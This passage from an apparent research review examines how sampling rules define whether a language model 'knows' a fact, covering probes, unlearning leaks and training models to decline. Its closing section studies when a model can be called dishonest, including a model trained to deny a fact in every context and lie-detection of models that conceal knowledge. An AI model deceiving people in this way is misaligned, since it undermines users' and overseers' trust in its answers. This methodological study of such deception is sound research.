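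Adding the reference answer raises the probe's accuracy by 8 points. The gain is 11.9 points for Mistral, 9.1 for Llama and 3.9 for Gemma. The resulting accuracy is how often the model would be right if it always produced the correct answer at least once and the probe chose among its answers.

### How often chance would put the true answer first

A scorer that ordered one correct candidate and d wrong ones at random would rank the correct one first with probability 1/(d + 1). With four wrong candidates, as in the B58 example, that probability is 20 percent. A random scorer would match the observed rate of one in eight with about seven wrong candidates per question.

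Most questions probably have many more. The counts in the paper's check of its grader imply more than 200 different answers per question about spouses, and with 220 wrong candidates a random scorer would put the true answer first less than half a percent of the time. However, an average hides the questions with few candidates, which raise this chance the most. If a quarter of the questions with no correct sample have four wrong candidates and the rest have 300, the average is 226, but a random scorer would still put the true answer first about 5 percent of the time, which is two-fifths of the observed rate. Questions about manufacturers or record labels may well have fewer candidates than questions about spouses. The researchers could check this by averaging 1/(d + 1), where d is the number of wrong candidates, over all the questions with no correct sample.

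An answer can also rank first only because the others score even lower. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026), a study of models that conceal what they know, rebuilds a list of candidates from sampled answers and finds that some candidate always looks recognised. It therefore uses how high the top score is, which is low when the model recognises none of the candidates. A minimum score for the probe in *Inside-Out* would similarly separate clear recognition from cases where the top answer scores only slightly higher than other poor options.

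Grading errors may also explain why some questions have no correct sample. The researchers checked 135 rejected answers about spouses, and all were wrong. With a check of that size, up to about 2 percent of all rejected answers could still be correct. The true rate is probably much lower, because most rejected answers name someone else. But the grader rejected more than 311,000 answers about spouses, so even a rate of 0.1 percent would mean about 300 missed correct answers, and one is enough to change a question's verdict from unknown to known.

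### Whether the probe reads the form of the answer

The reference answers come from Wikidata and may differ in length, completeness or style from the other candidates, which the model wrote. The probe could have learned to detect these differences in training. Its correct examples were greedy answers that exactly matched the reference, while its wrong examples were sampled at temperature 2, which makes unusual wordings much more common. A probe that had learned to score standard full names higher would rank a reference answer highly even without any information about the fact.

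The B58 scores fit this explanation, although one example isn't enough to confirm it. "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo" are both correct, but the probe gives the reference wording almost six times the score. It also scores "BMW Group" higher than "BMW".

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) argues that a probe shows something about a model's internal information only if it beats a classifier that uses only surface features of the prompt, such as length, topic or keywords, and that most probing studies omit this control. *Inside-Out* partly avoids the problem because it compares candidate answers to the same question. Features of the question therefore can't determine how the candidates are ranked, though features of the answers still can.

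Surface features can be enough to match a probe. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose one answer from a group of four sampled answers on each of 39 questions, where every group contained both right and wrong answers. It chose a correct one 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and whether it contained a final-answer line, chose correctly 35 times. Most of the groups contained an answer with no readable result, which was easy to avoid. On a second set of 32 questions, the probe was right 27 times and the surface selector 24 times, a difference too small to be conclusive.

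Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) make a broader criticism in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, which discusses *Inside-Out* as closely related work. They report that when models generate answers freely, ten features of the visible answer text predict correctness at least as well as probes do. In their main experiment, Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, had to say whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96 percent of the time, and the difference between the model's own logits for "yes" and "no" did so 89 percent of the time. The model's output contained most of the information, but the threshold for "yes" was too low. Moving it raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent.

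*Inside-Out* ranks candidates without using a threshold, so a misplaced threshold can't explain its results. P(True) depends on the same kind of difference between two logits, and the probe still beat it for every model and relation. P(True) was the best of the three methods that use token probabilities, so the models were better at judging answers than at producing them, even without a probe.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to P(True), however, because it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score and the paper's measure counts ties as failures. The tie may come from rounding. To three decimals, the three P(True) scores above 0.9 match 251/256, 241/256 and 237/256, which are values that a common 16-bit number format can store in that range.

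The researchers could directly test whether the probe responds to the form of an answer instead of the fact by adding another question's reference answer to the candidates. For a question about one person's spouse, they could add the spouse of someone else in the dataset. If the probe often ranked that name first, it would be responding to form.

### Recognising and knowing

Even if the probe responds to the fact, picking out a correct answer takes much less information than producing it. Identifying one name among 221 takes at most 7.8 bits, while identifying one person among the world's 8.2 billion takes about 33. A student who can't name the author of a novel may still choose the right one from a list of five. Most people would say the student knows something about the book, but fewer would say the student knows who wrote it.

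Gekhman and colleagues compare their result to the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which someone can't recall a word they know. The person has usually shown that they know the word in other ways, such as by using it before. For a model, similar evidence would be producing the answer under another prompt or after reasoning. A probe is also separate from the model, and Villuri and colleagues cite the warning that a model doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can read.

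*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) tests something between recognition and production. The model can generate only names from a fixed list of entities, a constraint that substantially improved the accuracy of open models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. The model still has to find the answer, but it can't lose credit for unexpected wording. The list also helps somewhat by ruling out other answers.

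Whether these facts should count as unknown therefore depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to predict what its users will see can count them as unknown, because the model almost never gives the answer. Someone checking whether a model has stored sensitive information should not count them as unknown, because information that a probe can detect may come out in other ways.

### Supplying the first token

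*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, October 2026) tests for unexpressed knowledge without a probe, by starting the model's response with the first token of the reference answer and letting the model continue with greedy decoding. The study covers 16 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 families, with 270 million to 72 billion parameters. Its main results exclude one-token answers, because the cue would give away the whole answer.

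On three sets of English questions, the cue corrected between 22 and 49 percent of each model's errors. The share was above 40 percent for all but the three weakest models and did not fall with model size. The cue also made some correct answers wrong, including 5.5 percent of them for Llama 3.1 8B. Giving a model a random first token lowered accuracy by 22.7 percentage points on average. In two Llama models, giving the most probable wrong token lowered it by 7 to 15 points.

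These controls show that the cue has to be right, but a right cue would also help a model that was only guessing. In the paper's example, someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P" could guess Paris. Sok and colleagues accept that a corrected answer doesn't by itself show that the model has stored the fact.

They therefore ran a second control on questions where the correct first token was outside the most probable tokens that together make up 95 percent of the probability. They paired questions with the same type of answer, such as a person or a place, and tested each question once with its own first token and once with its partner's. The results below are for pairs in which the model gave the two tokens similar probabilities. If the model were only using the first token as a hint, it should continue from both with about the same confidence. The researchers measured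 confidence by how concentrated the probabilities of the following tokens were.

| Model | Questions | Correct start changes the answer | Wrong start changes the answer | More confident after the correct start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,332 | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1,485 | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2,845 | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,760 | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

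Both starts usually changed the answer, so a changed answer mainly shows that the model was unsure. The models were more confident after the correct start only somewhat more often than the 50 percent expected by chance. Llama 3.1 8B would get its 66.7 percent if it recognised a third of the correct starts and did no better than chance on the rest. Some of that recognition may come from partial knowledge, such as a person's nationality, since paired questions share only a type of answer.

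The researchers also sampled 16 answers with written reasoning to each question. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least one sample was correct for 77 percent of the errors that the cue had fixed, compared with 59 percent of all errors. They treat this as a sign that the model had stored the facts. But lucky guesses can inflate this any-of-k criterion (k = 16), and an answer that is easy to guess from its first token may also be easy to guess in 16 tries.

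The study gives only limited support to the claim in *Inside-Out* because it starts from errors under greedy decoding, and 1,000 samples might include the correct answer to many of those questions. The errors most relevant to that claim are the 13.6 percent where the correct first token ranked below 1,000th, so its probability was under 0.1 percent. Averaged over the 16 models, the cue still fixed 30.3 percent of these, compared with 65.5 percent when the token ranked second to fifth. These figures appear to include one-token answers and lack the control that uses wrong starts.

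The models also rarely found the correct start without help. When Llama 3.1 8B completed an answer from each of 36 possible first characters, at least one answer was correct for 64.2 percent of questions. Choosing the most probable of the 36 was right on only 52.2 percent, slightly better than the 50.0 percent for greedy decoding. When the greedy answer began with the wrong character, the model was more confident after the correct character than after a typical alternative 82.7 percent of the time, but more confident than after its own wrong choice only 39.9 percent of the time. On 7.2 percent of questions, the probe in *Inside-Out* ranked the true answer above every wrong one, including the one the model preferred. If that result holds up after the checks for chance and form, hidden states contain information about the answer that the model's confidence doesn't reveal.

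## Majority, frequency and all-of-k criteria, and what the choice changes

Some studies need a list of the facts a model knows, and p alone doesn't determine which facts belong on it. Besides the any-of-k criterion, three rules can produce such a list from the same samples. The majority criterion counts a fact as known if more than half of the sampled answers are correct, and the all-of-k criterion counts it only if all of them are. A frequency criterion either sets some other minimum share of correct answers, such as 80 percent, or counts a fact as known if the correct answer is the one the model gives most often.

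The table applies four rules to five facts with different values of p. Each cell gives the more likely verdict and the chance that a run of samples passes.

| p | Any of 10 | Any of 1,000 | Majority of 10 | All of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | known (over 99.9%) | known (over 99.9%) | known (over 99.9%) | known (60%) |
| 0.6 | known (over 99.9%) | known (over 99.9%) | known (63%) | unknown (0.6%) |
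| 0.2 | known (89%) | known (over 99.9%) | unknown (0.6%) | unknown (under 0.1%) |
| 0.02 | unknown (18%) | known (over 99.9%) | unknown (under 0.1%) | unknown (under 0.1%) |
| 0.0005 | unknown (0.5%) | unknown (39%) | unknown (under 0.1%) | unknown (under 0.1%) |

The model usually counts as knowing four of the five facts under any-of-1,000, three under any-of-10, two under the majority criterion and one under all-of-10, even though its answers come from the same distributions under every criterion.

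Raising k lowers the any-of-k threshold and raises the all-of-k threshold. A run passes the all-of-k criterion half the time at p = 2^(−1/k), which is 93.3 percent for ten samples and 99.93 percent for 1,000. With no limit on k, a model that samples without truncation would know every fact under the any-of-k criterion and none under the all-of-k criterion. The majority threshold stays at one half, and a larger k only makes the verdict more consistent. The fact with p = 0.6 passes 63 percent of runs of ten but practically every run of 1,000. Ties count as failures, so a fact with p = 0.5 passes only 38 percent of runs of ten. An odd k avoids ties.

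Whether a fact passes the most-frequent-answer criterion also depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. For the fact with p = 0.2, if the other 80 percent of samples all give the same wrong answer, that answer is clearly the most frequent and the fact fails. If they spread evenly over 20 wrong answers, the correct one is five times as common as any other and the fact passes. The majority criterion rejects the fact in both cases.

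### Estimating the stricter rules from the same samples

The all-of-k criterion comes from tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, where a user needs the agent to succeed every time. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, the benchmark τ-bench introduced the measure under the name pass^k, along with an unbiased estimator. If c of n samples are correct, the estimate is

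all-of-k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The numerator counts the runs of k that contain only correct answers, so it is zero if c is smaller than k. For the majority criterion, the numerator instead counts the runs in which more than half of the answers are correct. With six correct answers in ten and k = 5, there are 252 possible runs. All of them contain at least one correct answer, 186 (74 percent) contain at least three, and 6 (2.4 percent) contain only correct answers.

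Putting c/n into p^k instead gives too high a figure on average, because the curve p^k bends upward. For a fact with p = 0.6, the true chance that five samples are all correct is 7.8 percent, but the plug-in estimate from ten samples averages 13.3 percent. The plug-in estimate for the any-of-k criterion is too low on average, so a study that uses both estimates will make a model look more consistent than it is and less able to find a correct answer in several tries.

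The unbiased all-of-k estimator has the same variance at p as the unbiased pass-at-k estimator has at 1 − p, so the all-of-k estimate is noisy for facts the model nearly always gets right. Even ten correct answers out of ten are compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a p as low as 74 percent.

### Storing a fact and answering questions about it

These rules test whether a model answers one question reliably, but there can be many questions about the same fact. Calderon and colleagues therefore combine the majority criterion with rules about contexts. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, has 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each. One of these facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money.

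Two of the questions test whether the model has encoded the fact. One gives the model the article text up to the bassist's name to continue, and the other gives it the same text followed by a question about him. Four others test whether it knows the fact without that text. Two ask for the bassist and two ask the reverse, for the band, with one formal and one conversational phrasing in each pair. The last four are multiple-choice versions.

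The researchers draw eight answers to each question at temperature 1, and a question passes if more than half of the gradable answers are correct. A fact counts as encoded if at least one of the two encoding questions passes, and as known if all four knowledge questions pass. The researchers treat reproducing a fact in some context as enough to show that the model stores it, but hold that knowing it shouldn't depend on the phrasing or direction of the question. Models answer the knowledge questions both with and without thinking (written reasoning before the answer), but answer the encoding questions only without it, because thinking could let them work out a fact they haven't stored.

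The table gives the results for all 13 models as percentages of the facts. It leaves out facts that a model knew only with thinking and failed to reproduce in the encoding test, which made up at most 3.2 percent of the facts for any model.

| Model | Encoded | Known without thinking | Known only with thinking | Encoded but not known | Neither encoded nor known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 |
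| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 73.2 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5 | 66.4 | 13.0 | 18.1 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.1 | 45.0 | 19.2 | 26.9 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 82.8 | 43.5 | 20.3 | 19.0 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 41.1 | 14.6 | 28.1 | 14.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 |
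| Gemma 3 12B | 63.8 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 32.8 | 35.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models encode 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without thinking, they fail to recall 26 to 34 percent according to the paper's results, or 25 to 33 percent according to its introduction. Calderon and colleagues conclude that when the best models fail on a fact of this kind, they have usually encoded it but can't retrieve it. In the Gemma 3 family, larger models encode far more facts, but the share of facts that are encoded but can't be recalled is also higher at 27 billion parameters than at 1 billion.

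Part of the gap between encoding and knowing comes from the rules themselves. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two questions that test whether it can reproduce the fact in context, and as known if it passes all four questions that ask about the fact. Suppose a model has p = 0.6 on all six questions. With eight samples, it passes each question 59 percent of the time, so the fact counts as encoded about 84 percent of the time but as known only 12 percent of the time, even though the model is equally good at both kinds of question. Calderon and colleagues tried five thresholds other than one half and found that the best models still encoded nearly everything, even when almost every answer had to be correct. They did not test how much of the gap comes from requiring one pass out of two for encoding but four out of four for knowing.

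The same difference can widen the contrast between popular and obscure facts. For Gemini 3 Pro, encoding falls from 99.5 percent for facts from the most visited pages to 94.5 percent for those from the least visited, while recall of the encoded facts falls from 84.6 to 63.3 percent. Suppose that each question passes 95 percent of the time for popular facts and 85 percent for obscure ones, independently of the others. Even if the context gave no help, the share of facts with at least one pass in two would fall by 2 points and the share with four passes in four by 29. Real questions about the same fact tend to pass or fail together, so the actual effect must be smaller.

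Comparing directions is fairer because the same rule applies to both. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of its encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74 percent in reverse. When the models only had to choose among four options, reverse questions were no harder. In the larger models, 40 to 50 percent of the failures occurred only on the reverse questions, so a researcher who asked only in the original direction would count many of these facts as known. Phrasing made no significant difference in any of 104 statistical tests.

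The number of correct answers required can also reverse a conclusion about whether thinking helps. Calderon and colleagues compared how often a model would get at least one of eight answers right with how often it would get nearly all of them right. In models trained to think before answering, thinking improved both. In the three larger Gemma 3 models, a prompt to reason step by step made at least one correct answer more likely but consistently correct answers less likely. The prompt would therefore appear to help these models recall facts under an any-of-8 rule but hurt recall under a rule that required seven correct answers.

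### Testing the whole distribution of answers

All of these rules reduce the samples to a count of correct answers. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, instead run statistical tests on how the answers divide among the options. They compare two models on a three-option question, where one gives the options probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and the other 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, is about 1.37 bits for both, but only the second model has one answer that is clearly the most likely.

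The framework first looks for signs that the model has no answer and then narrows down the set of answers it favours:

1. If significantly more than half of the responses are refusals or name something outside the options, the model's knowledge is "absent".
2. If the remaining answers don't differ significantly from uniform guessing, it is also absent.
3. Otherwise, a likelihood ratio test checks whether two options are equally probable and more probable than the third. With more options, this step repeats until only two are left.
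4. A binomial test then checks whether the model gives one of these two significantly more often than the other. If so, its knowledge is "consistent", and if not, it is "conflicting".

Consistent knowledge is correct if the favoured answer is right, and conflicting knowledge is correct if one of the two answers is right. Each kind can be correct or incorrect, so there are five possible statuses, including absent knowledge.

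Xiao and colleagues applied the tests to nine models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. They drew 100 answers per question, spread over 20 paraphrases, at temperature 1 with reasoning. The questions were about clinical trials, medical research, Google searches and facts that span several Wikipedia articles. The models had consistent knowledge more often than conflicting knowledge, and when it conflicted, the correct answer was usually among those they favoured. On three-option questions, the any-of-k criterion would be useless at this sample size because 100 uniform guesses almost always include the right option. The test for uniform guessing classes the knowledge of a model that guesses this way as absent.

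The verdict still depends on the number of samples. If a model gives the correct option half the time, one wrong option 40 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, 100 samples usually can't separate the top two, so its knowledge is classified as conflicting. With 1,000 samples the difference is significant, and the same knowledge is classified as consistent and correct. Xiao and colleagues chose 100 because the statuses had stabilised by then, but they checked this for only one model on one dataset. The framework also treats refusals as a sign that knowledge is absent. A model that usually declines to answer but always names the right company when it does would count as having no knowledge of the fact.

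### Labels for training a model to decline

Before training a model to decline questions it can't answer, developers have to decide which questions those are. *R-Tuning* (2023), an early method of this kind, trains a model on answers followed by statements of how sure it is, then asks it after each new answer whether it is sure. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) prompts the model to reply only "I don't know" if it doesn't know the answer.

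Developers can use sampled answers to label facts as known or unknown for training, and the labeling rule determines which questions the model learns to attempt. Under any-of-1,000, the fact with p = 0.02 is labeled "known", so the developer trains the model to answer a question that it gets wrong 98 times in 100. Under all-of-10, the fact with p = 0.95 is labeled "unknown" in 40 percent of runs, and in those runs the developer trains the model to withhold an answer that is right 19 times in 20.

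The better rule depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −w. Answering then gains points on average if

p − (1 − p) × w > 0, or p > w / (1 + w)

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold is one half, which is the majority criterion. If the harm is nine times the benefit, as it might be in medicine, the threshold is 90 percent. All-of-10, with its soft threshold of 93.3 percent, suits cases where the harm is about 14 times the benefit. Any-of-10 is suitable only if one correct answer makes up for about 14 wrong ones, and any-of-1,000 only if it makes up for more than 1,400. A frequency criterion whose threshold reflects the ratio of harm to benefit therefore suits this purpose best.

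Facts close to the threshold still get labels partly by chance, so two facts with the same p can end up with opposite training examples. A middle class reduces the problem. *Drawing the Line* (2024), which trains models that read images to decline some questions, uses thresholds of 0.8 and 0.2 to sort its examples into known, mixed and unknown. If a developer applied these thresholds to the share of correct answers in ten samples, a fact with p = 0.5 would be labeled mixed 89 percent of the time, and known or unknown about 5 percent of the time each. Under the majority criterion with nine samples, it would be labeled known half the time and unknown the other half.

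Training a model to decline may also be harder for some unknown facts than for others. If the model consistently gives the same wrong answer, its answers show no sign of doubt that it could learn to treat as a reason to decline.

Grading errors matter here too. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* tests its models by counting an open-ended answer as correct if any accepted answer appears in the response. Such a loose check would be risky for labeling facts under the any-of-k criterion, because one false match is enough to label a fact as known.

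To check whether a trained model declines the right questions, *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) first lets the model leave questions unanswered, then asks the refused ones again with an instruction that requires an answer. A correct second answer suggests that the refusal was unnecessary. This is weak evidence for a single question, since a fact with p = 0.2 looks wrongly refused one time in five. Over many refused questions, though, the share of correct answers is a fair estimate of their average p under the second prompt, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide which individual facts the model knows.

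Another approach is to ask questions that have no answer. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) tests its models on UnknownBench, where some questions are about invented concepts and others have a noun replaced by something that doesn't exist. Its Recall Rewrite method led to substantially more refusals on these questions than the other methods did, and also to the most refusals on factual questions. This approach needs no rule about k, because nobody could know the answers. But it can't show whether a model also declines questions about real facts it doesn't know, since those questions may sound ordinary.

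### Checking whether unlearning removed a fact

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it loses particular information, such as private details or copyrighted text, but keeps its other abilities. Developers have mostly tested the result with greedy decoding, but a fact may be missing from the model's usual answer while p is still well above zero.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) tested a version of Llama 2 from which other researchers had tried to remove everything about Harry Potter. Greedy decoding suggested that the removal had worked, but sampled answers still contained the right keywords for some questions. Scholten and colleagues calculated an upper confidence bound on the probability that the next answer would reveal the information, instead of asking whether any sample was correct.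 This bound was above 10 percent for 38 percent of the questions.

The upper bound on the probability of a correct answer depends on both the number of correct samples and the total number. At 95 percent confidence, it is about 0.3 percent with no correct answers in 1,000 samples and about 2.9 percent with 20. The any-of-k criterion counts the fact as known in the second case but not the first, although the bounds show that both probabilities are low and how far apart they could be.

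*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses the any-of-k criterion. It measures the expected score of the most revealing of k answers, which equals pass-at-k when each answer is either right or wrong. The paper estimates this score the same way as pass-at-k, from 200 samples per question. The main test used a small Llama 3.2 model and TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, so no model could have learned the facts before the experiment. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The table gives the share of questions with at least one answer that did, at temperature 1 without truncation.

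| Model | 1 sample | 8 samples | 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 28.8% | 63.5% | 88.6% |
| Retrained without the facts | 16.9% | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| After unlearning with GradDiff | 26.1% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| After unlearning with NPO | 20.6% | 47.6% | 74.5% |
| After unlearning with BLUR-NPO | 10.9% | 30.7% | 55.2% |
| After unlearning with LoUK | 4.9% | 20.4% | 60.2% |
| After unlearning with PMC | 1.0% | 4.7% | 14.9% |
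| After unlearning with RULE-GradDiff | 0.1% | 0.6% | 4.1% |

Reisizadeh and colleagues conclude that almost all existing methods fail to make a model forget, since the scores rise steeply with k. But the retrained model, which never saw the facts, also passes on 62.2 percent of the questions at k = 128. Using its score as a guessing baseline changes the verdict on some methods. NPO and GradDiff leave the model above the baseline, with a normalised coverage of about 33 and 56 percent, compared with 70 percent for the original model before unlearning. BLUR-NPO and LoUK score below the baseline at every k, so their averages are not evidence that the model still holds the facts. The model could still reveal a few facts often while its average stays low, if it declines or avoids most of the other questions.

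A question from a different benchmark, based on news articles, shows how a guess can look like a leak. The question is which number will replace bus route 666 to Hel, in Poland, and the answer is 669. The model retrained without the article gave an irrelevant string of codes under greedy decoding, but one of its 64 sampled answers was 669. Anyone who assumes the new number will be close to the old one can guess it in a few tries.

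RULE-GradDiff, the researchers' own method, scores 4.1 percent at k = 128, far below the rate at which a model without the facts guesses them. This suggests that the training taught the model to avoid the right answers, which is different from never having learned them. Avoidance may be an advantage if the aim is that nobody ever sees the information, but a model meant to behave as though it had never seen the data should score close to 62.2 percent.

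Sampling settings can also hide knowledge that remains after unlearning. On TOFU, scores hardly rose with k at a top-p threshold of 0.2, even at temperature 1, but rose clearly at temperature 0.2 with no truncation. The any-of-k criterion again has a high baseline in a third test, which uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology. With four options, eight uniformly random guesses include the right one 90 percent of the time. After unlearning with NPO, however, the score stayed at 26 percent for every k. When the researchers added a fifth option for not knowing, the model chose it more than 90 percent of the time. They also graded free-form answers, which is a better test because the model has no options to pick from.

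A single greedy answer or a majority criterion can make a fact seem removed when the model still reveals it in one answer out of five. A large k without a baseline can make guessing look like a leak. To test removal, evaluators should report an upper bound on p, the probability that a sampled answer reveals the fact, for each fact, alongside the value of p in a model that never saw it. Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so evaluators may need a substitute baseline, such as the same question about invented people.

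The more times someone could ask, the lower the bound has to be. To keep the chance of a leak in 1,000 answers below 5 percent, p must be below about 0.005 percent. Showing this for a single fact with 95 percent confidence takes about 58,000 samples without a correct answer. No method could meet that standard for a guessable fact without also suppressing lucky guesses, so the standard makes sense only for information such as passwords or identity numbers.

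### Calling a model dishonest

If a model occasionally states a truth that it usually denies, an observer might conclude that it knows the truth and is lying when it denies it. This conclusion relies on the any-of-k criterion for the claim that the model knows the truth.

Ordinary sampling produces this pattern wherever p is low but above zero. In *Inside-Out*, nearly a quarter of the questions had a correct answer among the 1,000 samples but not under greedy decoding. By this argument, the three models were lying about all of those questions, including ones about who married whom and which company makes a vehicle. The argument also implies too much about any single question. Gemma usually says BMW makes the B58 and occasionally says Volvo does, so an observer who believed BMW was right could accuse it of lying whenever it said "Volvo".

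The statuses that Xiao and colleagues define describe these cases better than lying does. Gemma's answers to the B58 question are consistent and wrong, as a mistaken speaker's would be. A model that gives the truth and a falsehood about equally often has conflicting knowledge, and its inconsistency doesn't show that it believes one answer but prefers to give the other. Lying requires a stable belief and a statement that contradicts it, and neither status includes both.

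Crediting a model with knowing everything it has encoded would also lead us to mistake some wrong answers for lies. For about a third of the WikiProfile facts, GPT-5 can reproduce the fact in its original context but fails at least one of the direct or reverse questions about it when it can't think first. In some of these cases, it gives a wrong answer despite having encoded the fact. Thinking helps it recall many of these facts, which fits a failure of recall better than an intention to deceive.

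Stronger evidence would come from asking the same question under two conditions. In the neutral condition, an evaluator would have to show that the model reliably gives the true answer across different phrasings. In the second, the model would have a reason to say something else, such as an instruction to promote a product, and would have to give the falsehood just as reliably. If p, the probability of a true answer, is 0.95 in the neutral condition and 0.05 in the second, the model had the answer and stopped giving it. If p is 0.02 in both, the rare true answers are not evidence about the model's honesty.

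The neutral condition needs a strict rule, because the main risk is a false accusation. The all-of-k criterion is reasonable for small k but too strict for large k. A model that answers correctly with probability p = 0.999 fails it 63 percent of the time at k = 1,000. A high frequency threshold with a confidence level works better. To show at 95 percent confidence that p is above 90 percent, an evaluator needs 29 correct answers out of 29, or a longer run if there are any errors.

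Irrelevant changes to a prompt can also move p, as the choice of worked examples did in the SliCK study, so a change in p between the conditions is not proof on its own. The evaluator should add a control prompt of similar length and style that gives the model no reason to mislead. If p falls as much with the control, the extra text is the more likely cause.

A strict rule will miss some real deception. A developer could train a model to deny a fact in every context, including neutral ones, and its samples would look like those of a model that has learned something false. A rare true answer could then be a useful reason to investigate, as long as the investigator expects to find no deception in most such cases. Telling the two models apart takes evidence other than sampled answers, such as the recognition tests in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* or records of what the developer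 trained the model to say.
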